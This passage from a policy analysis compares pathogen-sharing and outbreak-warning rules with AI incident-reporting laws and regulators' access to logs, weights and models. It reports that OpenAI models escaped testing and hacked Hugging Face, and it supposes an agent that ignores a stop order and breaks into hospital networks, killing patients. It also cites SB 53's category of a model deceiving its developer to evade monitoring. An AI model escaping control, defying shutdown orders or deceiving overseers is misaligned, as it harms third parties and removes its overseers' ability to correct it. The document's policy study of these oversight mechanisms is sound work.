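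In November, Pakistan's delegate answered this on behalf of the Eastern Mediterranean countries: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A company that takes a virus from an infected traveller may later face a claim from the country of origin, so it has some reason to value legal certainty. But it is doubtful that this certainty is worth donating a tenth of its vaccines in the middle of a pandemic.

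A country's leverage is also greatest in the first days of an outbreak, before travellers carry the virus abroad. Its threat to withhold samples is therefore most effective when withholding them would do the most damage.

### Whether contracts would slow the science

Love's second objection is that conditions on access would slow research. Scientists learn more from a genome when they can combine it with patient records, animal experiments, wastewater samples and other data. If every sequence comes with restrictions on its use and a duty to track later transfers, researchers will find it harder to pool data or share it with colleagues.

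Supporters of the federated model reply that registration and openness are compatible. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan point to GISAID, which Germany has often described as open access even though users must register and accept a data access agreement. Southern African laboratories used GISAID to share the Omicron genomes within days, so registration alone need not cause much delay. But GISAID restricts users less than the federated model would, because registered users can download sequences.

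The drug industry is also worried. IFPMA's *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026) describes a clear shift away from the open systems that scientists used in past outbreaks. The quick release of the Ebola genomes in May 2026 is somewhat reassuring.

Love adds that AI makes it harder to prove who used which sequences. A model trained on millions of viral sequences may propose a vaccine without anyone being able to show that a particular country's sequence contributed to it. This is a strong argument against charging companies according to proven use, but a weaker one against the federated model, where a company takes on its obligations before it sees the data and nobody has to prove afterwards how the data were used. However, if the same sequence is in an open database, the company can train its model on that copy without signing an agreement.

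### A condition on sales instead

Love proposes that governments use their control over markets instead of placing conditions on access to pathogens and sequences. To register or sell a vaccine against the pandemic pathogen in a member country, a manufacturer would have to show that it had a binding supply agreement with WHO. The rule would apply whether or not the company had used anything from the PABS system, and it would not affect sales of the same product for other diseases. A company that can get the virus from another country still cannot easily replace the European market. Scientists could use pathogens and sequences without first promising anyone vaccines.

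The rule depends on governments being willing to enforce it. If a pandemic had begun and a company with the only effective vaccine refused to sign, the regulator would have to keep the vaccine from its own population to secure doses for other countries. Few governments would hold out for long, and the company would know it. The rule would work better if companies had to sign well before an emergency, when refusing them would still do little harm.

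The rule would also need large markets to adopt it. The United States has left WHO and is unlikely to take part, so a company could keep selling there without any agreement. Love concedes that governments could ignore their obligations, just as some put national interests first during COVID-19, but says this is true of any system. He thinks the rule would still give WHO more leverage if enough countries adopted it and donors bought only from companies that complied. He says the opposition comes from countries that do not want to enforce the allocations or do not believe that others will.

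That second doubt is reasonable for a government that was among the last to get vaccines. Control over its own pathogens gives it only weak leverage, but it can use that leverage without anyone's help. Love is asking it to rely instead on stronger leverage held mostly by richer governments, including some that bought up vaccines in 2021. A Caribbean health minister could accept all of Love's criticisms of access contracts and still prefer to keep the contracts until the European Union had passed the necessary law.

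The minister would not have to choose at once, because Love's proposal lets WHO keep access agreements, registration and identifiers. Governments could adopt the sales rule first and relax the conditions on access after manufacturers had signed. They would then also have less reason to argue about notification. A company's duty to supply vaccines would no longer depend on what any country shared, so a government would gain nothing by bargaining over its agreement to warn WHO.

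## United States health aid in exchange for specimens

The United States has left WHO and takes no part in the talks on the annex. It asks countries that receive its health aid to promise to send it samples and sequence data directly. Each government signs a memorandum that sets out several years of aid, and some also sign a specimen-sharing agreement. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed memoranda, according to Think Global Health. The deals total at least US$26.7 billion, and the recipient governments are to pay roughly 40 percent of that.

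The United States sets the conditions for getting the samples it wants, whereas in Indonesia's dispute the government that held the samples set them. The United States can also withhold money for HIV treatment, malaria nets and laboratories.

### What the specimen agreement requires

American negotiators worked from a template, the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025). It covers new and emerging diseases that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic. When the United States requests specimens, the other country has five days to begin sharing them, with sequence data, unless the two governments agree on another date.

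Early reports described a stricter deadline than the specimen agreement's, under which nothing is due until the United States asks. Reuters' *US seeks pathogen data in exchange for foreign health aid, document shows* (2025) cited a draft that gave countries five days from an outbreak, and the template for the aid memorandum also counts from detection.

The template specimen agreement runs for 25 years, while the aid runs only from 2026 to 2030. Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* pointed out this mismatch. However, either side can leave the specimen agreement with a year's notice once the aid memorandum is no longer in effect. A country whose memorandum expired at the end of 2030 could therefore be out by January 2032, though the United States could keep using everything it had already received.

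The United States may also pass the specimens to up to ten American companies, universities or other bodies outside the government that can help develop tests, drugs or vaccines. The template does not require it to tell the country that supplied the specimens who the recipients are.

In return, if someone develops a product "primarily" from the country's specimens, the United States will give the country's request priority immediately after its own domestic need. It will also make its "best efforts" to supply the product at or below the price the United States pays. Both commitments depend on available funds and American law. A vaccine based on strains from several countries might not count as coming primarily from any of them, and the companies that receive the specimens make no commitments of their own.

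### A separate duty to warn Washington

The aid memorandum includes a duty to report outbreaks, but the specimen agreement does not. The template for the memorandum, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Understanding*, adopts the 7-1-7 target but names the United States as the recipient of the warning. The country receiving aid aims to send that warning within one day of detecting an outbreak.

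If the country misses these targets, the United States "may substantially decrease or eliminate" funding for one or more areas of cooperation in later years. A separate clause lets the United States change or end the aid if the country fails to deliver specimens. The two duties are in different documents, but failing to meet either one puts the same money at risk.

| | Notification to WHO | Warning under the aid template | Specimens under the template agreement |
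|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Four listed diseases, and events that meet the Annex 2 test | Any infectious disease outbreak | New and emerging diseases with epidemic potential |
| Clock starts with | The state's assessment | Detection | An American request |
| Time limit | 24 hours | One day | Five days to begin |
| Legally binding | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost of failure | No set penalty | Possible loss of aid | Possible loss of aid |

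By its own terms, the memorandum creates no legal obligations, but the specimen agreement does, and the State Department publishes signed copies in its treaty series. A poor country may take its non-binding commitment to warn Washington of outbreaks more seriously than its binding duty to warn WHO, because only breaking the first can cost it money.

Suppose the invented country has signed both templates. Its hospital flags the three pneumonia cases on 3 March, and the ministry hears of them on 7 March. The memorandum does not define detection. If detection means the hospital's alert, the ministry misses the deadline for notifying the United States before it learns of the cases. If detection means the day the ministry heard, it must notify the United States by 8 March. If the United States requested a specimen that day, the country would have to begin sharing by 13 March. Under the IHR, the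 ministry could finish its assessment and notify WHO on 10 March, two days after it told the United States.

Neither template forbids or delays notifying WHO, but the outbreak targets do not mention it. A ministry that has already written to the American embassy can send the same message to WHO within minutes, so the earlier American deadline might speed up the official warning. But a ministry short of staff has a financial reason to deal with the Americans first. The South Centre expects overlapping reporting requirements to slow cooperation with WHO, though no outbreak has yet confirmed this.

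Reporting an outbreak to the United States also does not replace reporting it to WHO. Under the memorandum's confidentiality clause, the United States should not share what it learns without the country's written consent, unless the law requires it to. The country can still share its own information, but its neighbours could not count on the United States to warn them.

### How the deals could discourage a warning

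The United States can request a specimen only if it knows there is one to request. A government that resents the specimen agreement therefore has a reason not to warn the United States, because a warning may lead to a request, which starts the five-day deadline. It also has a reason to hesitate before telling WHO, which may publish the news. The agreement creates this incentive even though it does not mention warnings. No country is known to have delayed a warning for this reason.

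The memoranda also offer a reward for meeting the targets. The U.S. Government's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with Uganda offers a bonus of up to a dollar per person, or US$45.9 million, for 2027 and again for 2028. Each year's maximum is nine times the US$5.1 million a year that the United States plans to spend on surveillance and outbreak response there. To earn the bonus, Uganda would have to meet all its outbreak targets and thirteen others, such as those for HIV treatment and bed nets, so warning promptly of an outbreak would improve its chances only a little.

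Strict scoring could even favour countries that record fewer outbreaks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with Nigeria, 33 percent of Nigerian health events met all three parts of 7-1-7 in 2025. If each outbreak had that chance independently, a country with three outbreaks would have about a 4 percent chance of meeting the standard in all of them, while a country that recorded none would pass automatically. American auditors may inspect up to 5 percent of facilities, which makes hiding an outbreak riskier. The United States may also combine the targets into a single score if this does not make a country less likely to qualify. *Where the Trump Administration's Global Health Agreements Stand*, from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, calls the all-or-nothing design worrying because it could penalise countries that make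 real but partial progress.

Another provision of Uganda's memorandum creates a better incentive. The United States plans to pay up to US$500,000 into a Ugandan emergency account within seven days of an outbreak, if Uganda has also contributed. The money would help with the response, and Uganda would not need a perfect score to receive it.

### What governments negotiated

Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) compares seven signed specimen agreements with the template. Public Citizen is an American advocacy group that campaigns for wider access to medicines and has sued the State Department for the texts of the deals. It opposes the arrangement, but readers can check most of its comparison against the published agreements.

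The review found that all seven agreements kept most of the template's wording. Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique gained the most. The United States must notify all three when it passes a specimen on, and they may redirect some of their aid to buy the resulting products. Nigeria and Uganda will also receive credit in publications, and Uganda was promised access "proportional to country needs". However, the same three agreements dropped the limit of ten recipients.

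| Agreement | Time to begin sharing | Term | Recipients outside the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 5 days | 25 years | Up to ten |
| Nigeria | 5 days | 5 years, renewable | No limit, with written notice |
| Mozambique | 8 working days | 5 years | No limit, with written notice |
| Eswatini | 7 days | 10 years | Up to ten |
| Cameroon | 5 days | 10 years, renewable | Up to ten |

The U.S. Department of State's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) with Mozambique requires a national authority to approve each transfer in advance on grounds of ethics, biosafety and security. This requirement applies only to specimens and related data, so it gives Mozambique no reason to delay an outbreak warning. Nigeria got the United States to promise, in their *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), to consult in good faith before cutting aid over specimens. The *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025)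 with Eswatini also calls for discussions before such a cut.

The aid memoranda also differ on outbreak warnings. Uganda kept the duty to notify the United States within a day. If it fails, the two governments are to look for the cause and draw up a joint plan, and the United States should reduce funding only as a last resort. Nigeria agreed to send the one-day warning to "the statutory body", apparently a Nigerian authority, and only to consult the United States. Nigeria therefore avoided a second international deadline, though it too could eventually lose aid for missing its targets.

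Cameroon accepted a clause that could delay the identification of a pathogen in an outbreak. The *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) covers the rare case in which a patient dies and is buried before anyone has taken enough material to share. If both governments agree that the specimen is too small to divide, Cameroon need not send it to the United States, but it may not share it with any other country or outside body either. On its face, this includes a WHO reference laboratory. If Cameroon's own laboratories could not identify the pathogen, the clause would prevent them from sending the specimen to an outside laboratory that might. Cameroon could still notify WHO of an unknown disease, but other countries would wait longer to learn what it was.

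Every agreement in the table also states that a country's participation in any multilateral system for sharing specimens must not interfere with its duties to the United States. A government could join the PABS system and still supply specimens to the United States, but it would have more trouble following the African Group's federated model, which requires users to accept benefit-sharing terms first. Public Citizen suggests that African governments always share sequences through common databases instead of sending them directly. They may not be free to do so, because the agreements seem to allow it only "if requested by the U.S. Government".

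### The American case for the deals

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has described the strategy as a way to stop outbreaks before they reach American shores while saving millions of lives. The U.S. Department of State's *MOU Template Companion Guide* required negotiators to include a commitment to sign a specimen agreement, and justified the 7-1-7 target as a way "to keep America safe from infectious disease threats". At the signing of Kenya's deal, Rubio also defended paying governments directly instead of funding outside organisations, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Ends 'NGO Industrial Complex' Model in New Health Deal With Kenya* (2025).

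The security argument has some merit, because laboratories that need a foreign virus can wait weeks or months for a permit, and a five-day deadline agreed in advance would avoid most of that delay. American companies may then develop a test or vaccine that other countries can use. The United States also pays for some of the laboratories and staff that find outbreaks, so it can reasonably expect prompt news from them. The threat to cut off unrelated treatment is harder to justify. A dispute over one virus could leave HIV patients without their medicines, and the agreements do not guarantee the supplying country a vaccine in return for taking that risk.

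### Refusals and revisions

Far fewer governments have signed specimen agreements than aid memoranda. *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, Public Citizen's running list of the deals, includes eleven specimen agreements, all in Africa. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026) put the number at nine or more in October, based on the published texts. According to Public Citizen, the State Department has reported agreements with Uganda and Ethiopia to Congress without releasing the wording. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the country worst hit by the Bundibugyo epidemic, is also among the eleven.

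Zimbabwe rejected its deal in February 2026, partly over specimens and health data. Nick Mangwana, a government spokesperson, objected that the country would supply raw materials for science "without any assurance" of access to the products. In September the United States ended all its health aid to Zimbabwe. Ghana also withdrew from negotiations over data and specimens, according to the Center for Global Development.

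Other governments kept the aid without accepting the specimen terms. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reported that an earlier draft of Kenya's agreement had put aid at risk if the country failed to share specimens. Kenya instead agreed to test outbreak specimens jointly with the United States, according to a health ministry official cited by Public Citizen. It still secured up to US$1.6 billion, although a court case over data privacy then delayed the deal. Tanzania has one of the largest aid packages, and its health minister said it had not signed a specimen agreement either.

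Zambia's talks had stalled, reportedly over American access to its mines. On 6 October its health minister, Roma Chilengi, announced a revised deal and said that Zambia "will not be obliged to share any specimen". Chilengi said the United States would contribute US$1.5 billion over five years. Public Citizen lists the signing date as 8 October.

The specimen terms are therefore negotiable, at least for some countries. Refusing them can mean losing aid, as it did for Zimbabwe, but the cases of Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia show that it doesn't have to. Namibia's case is unclear. Local media reported that it had rejected some of the clauses, and in September the United States said it would phase out its HIV funding there, but neither government publicly connected the two.

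### Laboratories as the penalty

The money at risk pays for some outbreak detection. Under Uganda's memorandum, the United States was to fund 900 of the country's 3,099 frontline laboratory workers in 2026 and US$52.8 million of its US$66.8 million in laboratory supplies. In Nigeria, the American share of funding for laboratory supplies was about three-quarters.

More than 90% of the American-funded supplies in Uganda are for HIV and tuberculosis, so losing them would not directly shut down outbreak testing. But under the memorandum, laboratories are to use the HIV and tuberculosis testing machines to detect other diseases too. The United States also helps to pay for the vehicles and motorbikes that carry samples to the laboratories. Without the machines or the transport, laboratories might never identify an unusual virus in a blood sample from a remote clinic.

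If the United States cut this funding to punish a country for withholding specimens, outbreak warnings from that country would probably arrive later, both for the United States and for WHO and the country's neighbours, who had no part in the dispute. The damage would be easy to miss in the three intervals, because they start at detection and so leave out outbreaks that nobody has found. The United States could avoid this by exempting laboratories and surveillance from cuts over specimens. Uganda's text offers some protection, since it calls for any cuts to be phased in ways that limit disruption.

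Even countries that comply will lose much of their American health funding. The Center for Global Development calculates that funding for the signatories will fall by 58 percent on average from its 2024 level. By 2030 Uganda is supposed to pay all of its frontline laboratory workers itself. If a signatory is slower to report an outbreak in 2029, the cause might therefore be the loss of funding rather than anything to do with specimens.

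Zimbabwe and Zambia are neighbours, and both objected to the specimen terms, but only Zambia kept its American aid. If Zimbabwe began to take longer to detect outbreaks while Zambia did not, that would suggest that the lost aid had slowed detection. It is too early to tell, because Zimbabwe's funding ended only in September 2026.

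## AI incident reports and access powers in current law

Like the American health deals, the European Union's AI Act covers warnings and access in separate provisions. A company must report a serious incident but need not attach logs or weights. The European Commission must request those under other articles, and can do so even without an incident. California and New York also require reports but don't give the state access to the model. The US federal government has obtained access to leading models before their release, without any incident, under a framework it calls voluntary.

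### What a company reports in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024) applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. They must report "relevant information about serious incidents", and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Act says only that they must do this "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

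- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the number of days. The deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware that its model was involved, which includes having a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

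| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It must also include "a description of material available" on the model's role in the incident. A company could meet this requirement by stating that it holds six hours of logs, without sending any of them. If the company doesn't yet know a required detail, it says so and files anyway.

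The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and files a final version within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and a description of its outputs. Regulators therefore learn some of what the logs contain, but the Code never requires the company to attach the logs or the model's weights.

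The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It also stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal wonders whether this will hold in practice. A company that expects its report to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to include little detail.

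A second reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the company must report an incident to the national authority where it occurred. The deadline is 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company may file an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the evidence but does not require the company to hand it over.

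No company has to file such a report yet. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers no systems until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those rules but not Article 73. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

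### Demanding documents and testing the model

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer of a general-purpose model to supply the documentation it must keep under the Act, or any additional information needed to assess its compliance. Signatories of the Code keep a file ready for this purpose, describing in detail the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures. Logs are not on that list, so the Commission would have to request them as additional information and explain why it needed them.

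The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it made its first formal requests on 24 August.

The EU AI Act's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It may do so to judge compliance, if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Neither ground requires an incident. To inspect a model after an incident report, the Commission must still make a separate request that gives its reasons and a deadline.

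The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows access to source code, the weights, and the computers that host the model, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation leaves it to each decision whether evaluators receive a copy of the weights or, for example, examine them on the company's own machines.

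The July amendments gave the AI Office more powers over products, such as chatbots or software agents, that a company builds on its own model. With some exceptions, the Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU and order it to give access to the product and retain data. The power to order retention may matter most after an incident. According to act legal, the Commission warned that information about the lead-up to an incident is easily lost or overwritten. A company may routinely delete its logs within weeks, whereas a laboratory can keep a virus in a freezer for years.

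A developer that ignores its reporting duty or a request for documents or access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The IHR have no such penalty.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

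- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. An analysis for the California Assembly summarises such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or US$1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

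Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. The list is therefore much narrower than the European one, in which serious property damage is enough.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

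These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict access to reports about internal use to staff who need them. SB 53 gives the state no right to test the model, read its logs or hold its weights. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could still seek documents through an ordinary investigation or lawsuit. The office also takes reports from the public, and the law protects employees who report concerns, so the state does not depend entirely on the company for information.

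The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two covered companies, OpenAI and xAI, from public information in January 2026. Newer and larger models have probably added to that number since.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a much shorter deadline. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The report must contain the same four items as in California, according to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Filing a report does not by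 itself give New York access to the model either.

The 72 hours start with the company's own determination, just as the IHR's 24 hours start with the state's own assessment. A company could therefore take three weeks to classify an event and still report on time. California's "discovering" also leaves room for delay, but less, because a company can discover an incident before formally classifying it.

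American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the states that have enacted incident reporting for leading models.

### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose an American company has signed the European Code and sells a software agent that runs on the company's own model. On 1 March 2027 the agent ignores an order to stop and breaks into the networks of two hospitals, one in Lyon and one in Sacramento. Equipment fails, and a patient dies in each hospital. The hospitals restore their systems the same day. On 4 March the company learns that its agent was responsible and shuts it down everywhere.

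In Europe the incident counts as both a death, which has a 10-day deadline, and a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline, so the company should report by 9 March. In California the company must report by 19 March, because it has lost control of a model and people have died.

The Commission then decides to investigate. On 16 March it requests the logs under Article 91 and gives the company two weeks to provide them. The Commission can't tell from the logs why the agent ignored the order, so on 20 April it requests access to the model under Article 92, again with a two-week deadline. The company finishes dealing with the incident on 30 April.

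| Date | What the AI Office or Commission gets | What California gets |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | **Notice:** the first report | Nothing yet |
| 19 March | | **Notice:** the only report SB 53 requires |
| 30 March | **Logs**, because the Commission requested them | No right to them under SB 53 |
| 6 April | **More detail:** the first update | No update required |
| 4 May | **Access to the model**, because the Commission requested it | No right to it under SB 53 |
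| 29 June | **More detail:** the final report, with the root cause | No final report required |

The AI Office receives the first notice 5 days after the company learns of its agent's role, the logs after 26 days, and access after 61. The Code sets a deadline only for the notice. The timing of the logs and access depends on when the Commission requests them and how long it gives the company to comply, and it might never request them.

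If the company normally deletes logs after 30 days, it would delete those from 1 March on 31 March, one day after the Commission's deadline. The Code requires signatories to keep, for at least five years, documentation of the relevant information they gather, but this may not cover raw logs that nobody has examined. As soon as the first report arrives, the AI Office could prevent the loss by ordering the company to retain its data. A regulator that receives reports but lacks access therefore needs a way to preserve the evidence.

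California's deadline would come first if the danger were continuing. If a copy of the agent had still been inside a hospital network on 4 March, the company would have had to alert an authority by 5 March. New York's deadline would depend on when the company's lawyers classified the event. The report would be due three days later, which would be 11 March if they classified it on 8 March and 25 March if they took until 22 March.

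A company might hesitate to report an incident in Europe because the report could lead the Commission to request logs and then the model, much as an outbreak warning to the United States can lead to a request for specimens. But the company would gain less from silence than a government might, because the Commission can make both requests without a report and the company risks a large fine for not filing one. In California, a report does not lead to access, so companies don't have this reason to stay silent, though they still have lawsuits and bad publicity to fear.

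### The first reports

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI filed a serious incident report under the EU AI Act, apparently about this hack. The consultant Bas Hennis thinks OpenAI may not have had to file it (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

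The Act's wording can support either opinion. A cyberattack is on the Code's list of incidents but not in the Act's definition, so it counts under the Act only if it causes one of the harms listed there, such as serious damage to property. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market, so a company could argue that it need not report an unreleased model's escape from a test. The Code covers the "entire model lifecycle", but it is voluntary and cannot widen the duty in the Act. This gap is serious because a laboratory's unreleased models are its newest and least understood.

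OpenAI did not file a formal report about a second event, the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. According to the article, the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, although the headline presents the missing report as a breach of the rules. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such events as the first test of whether the EU would enforce its rules.

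According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The hack fell outside the law's definition because no death, injury or billion-dollar loss is known to have resulted. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

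Neither the Commission nor California appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027. So far, the public record consists of one known filing and one known case in which no report was filed, both involving the same company. Two cases are far too few to show whether companies report on time, or whether the prospect of giving access makes them slower to report.

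### Federal access before release

The US federal government has obtained access to AI models without an incident having to occur first. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release since 2024, and other leading laboratories later agreed to do the same. No law required the companies to take part.

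In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). It calls the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the framework had to be voluntary because mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress, and the courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it without that authority.

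The government had other means of pressure, however. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's new models, a step that the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration.

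Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes from these events that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Two interventions within a month are good evidence that a company would find it risky to refuse access, but weaker evidence of a licensing system, because a licence normally has published conditions that an applicant can meet. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check what companies must provide under it, how the government protects that material, or whether the government also asks for incident reports.

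This arrangement resembles the specimen agreements more than it does European law. Each company negotiates access with a government that controls something the company needs, though here that is the freedom to release its product rather than health aid. The Commission also has strong powers over companies, but it must state its legal basis and reasons when it requests access, and a company can challenge the decision in court. An American company that gives access "voluntarily" has no formal decision to challenge.

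Access before release also cannot replace incident reports. Testers can find out what a model can do, but not what it will do over the following year in millions of conversations, or after someone connects it to a hospital network. A government that relied on early access alone would learn of failures after release from the press or the victims.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the framework leaves out open models, including leading Chinese ones. The government can test these models without permission because anyone can download their weights, but the framework gives it no way to get an incident report from the developer.

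### Who has to warn another government

Companies owe all these duties to their own regulators, or to regulators in places where they do business. Duties between governments exist mainly inside the EU. Under Article 73, a national authority must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident involving a high-risk system, whether or not the authority has acted on the incident. This requirement will matter only once the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply.

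When a company builds a high-risk system on its own model, the report will usually go to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the country where the company or its legal representative is based. The harm may have occurred in a different country. If the company in the example had its European representative in Dublin and its agent counted as high-risk, the AI Office would have to inform Ireland, but the clause would not require it to tell France, where the patient died.

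Officials may share information outside the EU but are not required to. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The AI Office may use information it collects with its new inspection and access powers only for the purposes of the Act, which could make officials hesitate to pass it on. California may forward incident reports to the federal government but does not have to, and SB 53 does not require anyone to notify other countries of an incident.

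In the hospital example, the AI Office would know by 9 March that the agent had also killed a patient in Sacramento. California might not hear from the company until 19 March. The AI Act would not oblige the Commission to warn California during those ten days, and California would have no duty to warn France if it heard first. The IHR would help only if the incident threatened to spread disease or otherwise endangered public health across borders. No treaty sets a deadline for one government to warn another about an AI incident as such, although there are proposals for one.

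## A separate warning duty for AI in an international agreement

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. They have not published a rule on when an alert is due or what it must contain. Researchers have proposed fuller arrangements, but none appears to settle whether a government that sends a warning would also have to provide logs, access to the model or its weights. Any argument for separating the duty to warn from a duty to provide these in an AI treaty must therefore be inferred from other fields. Most of the evidence comes from outbreaks, and two 1986 treaties on nuclear accidents provide a working design.

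### Warnings between governments

The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council published the same commitment with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen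 after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Karson and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, had worked out a more detailed version in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* after the two presidents met in Beijing in May. Under their provisional plan, each government would tell the other about malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, stolen model weights and unintended effects across borders. The channel would carry only technical facts, and the governments would use other channels to discuss attacks that one blamed on the other. Civilian agencies would run it, because military lines have failed when relations were bad. The existing defence link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China also did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing of its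 embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after an air collision near Hainan in 2001.

Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for joining. They think the best safeguard is for both governments to see roughly the same risk, so that neither can use its participation as leverage. This safeguard addresses concessions for joining the channel, but doesn't settle what a government may ask for after receiving a warning. Their channel would also be voluntary, so a government could withhold a warning without breaking a promise.

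Just Security published a proposal for a binding duty to exchange "incident data" within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border. The AI safety institutes of seven named members, including the United States, the European Union and India, would form a network with China to exchange it. "Incident data" could mean a one-page notice or a complete set of logs. If it meant logs, a government would have to send the evidence with the warning, and its lawyers would probably want to read all of it first.

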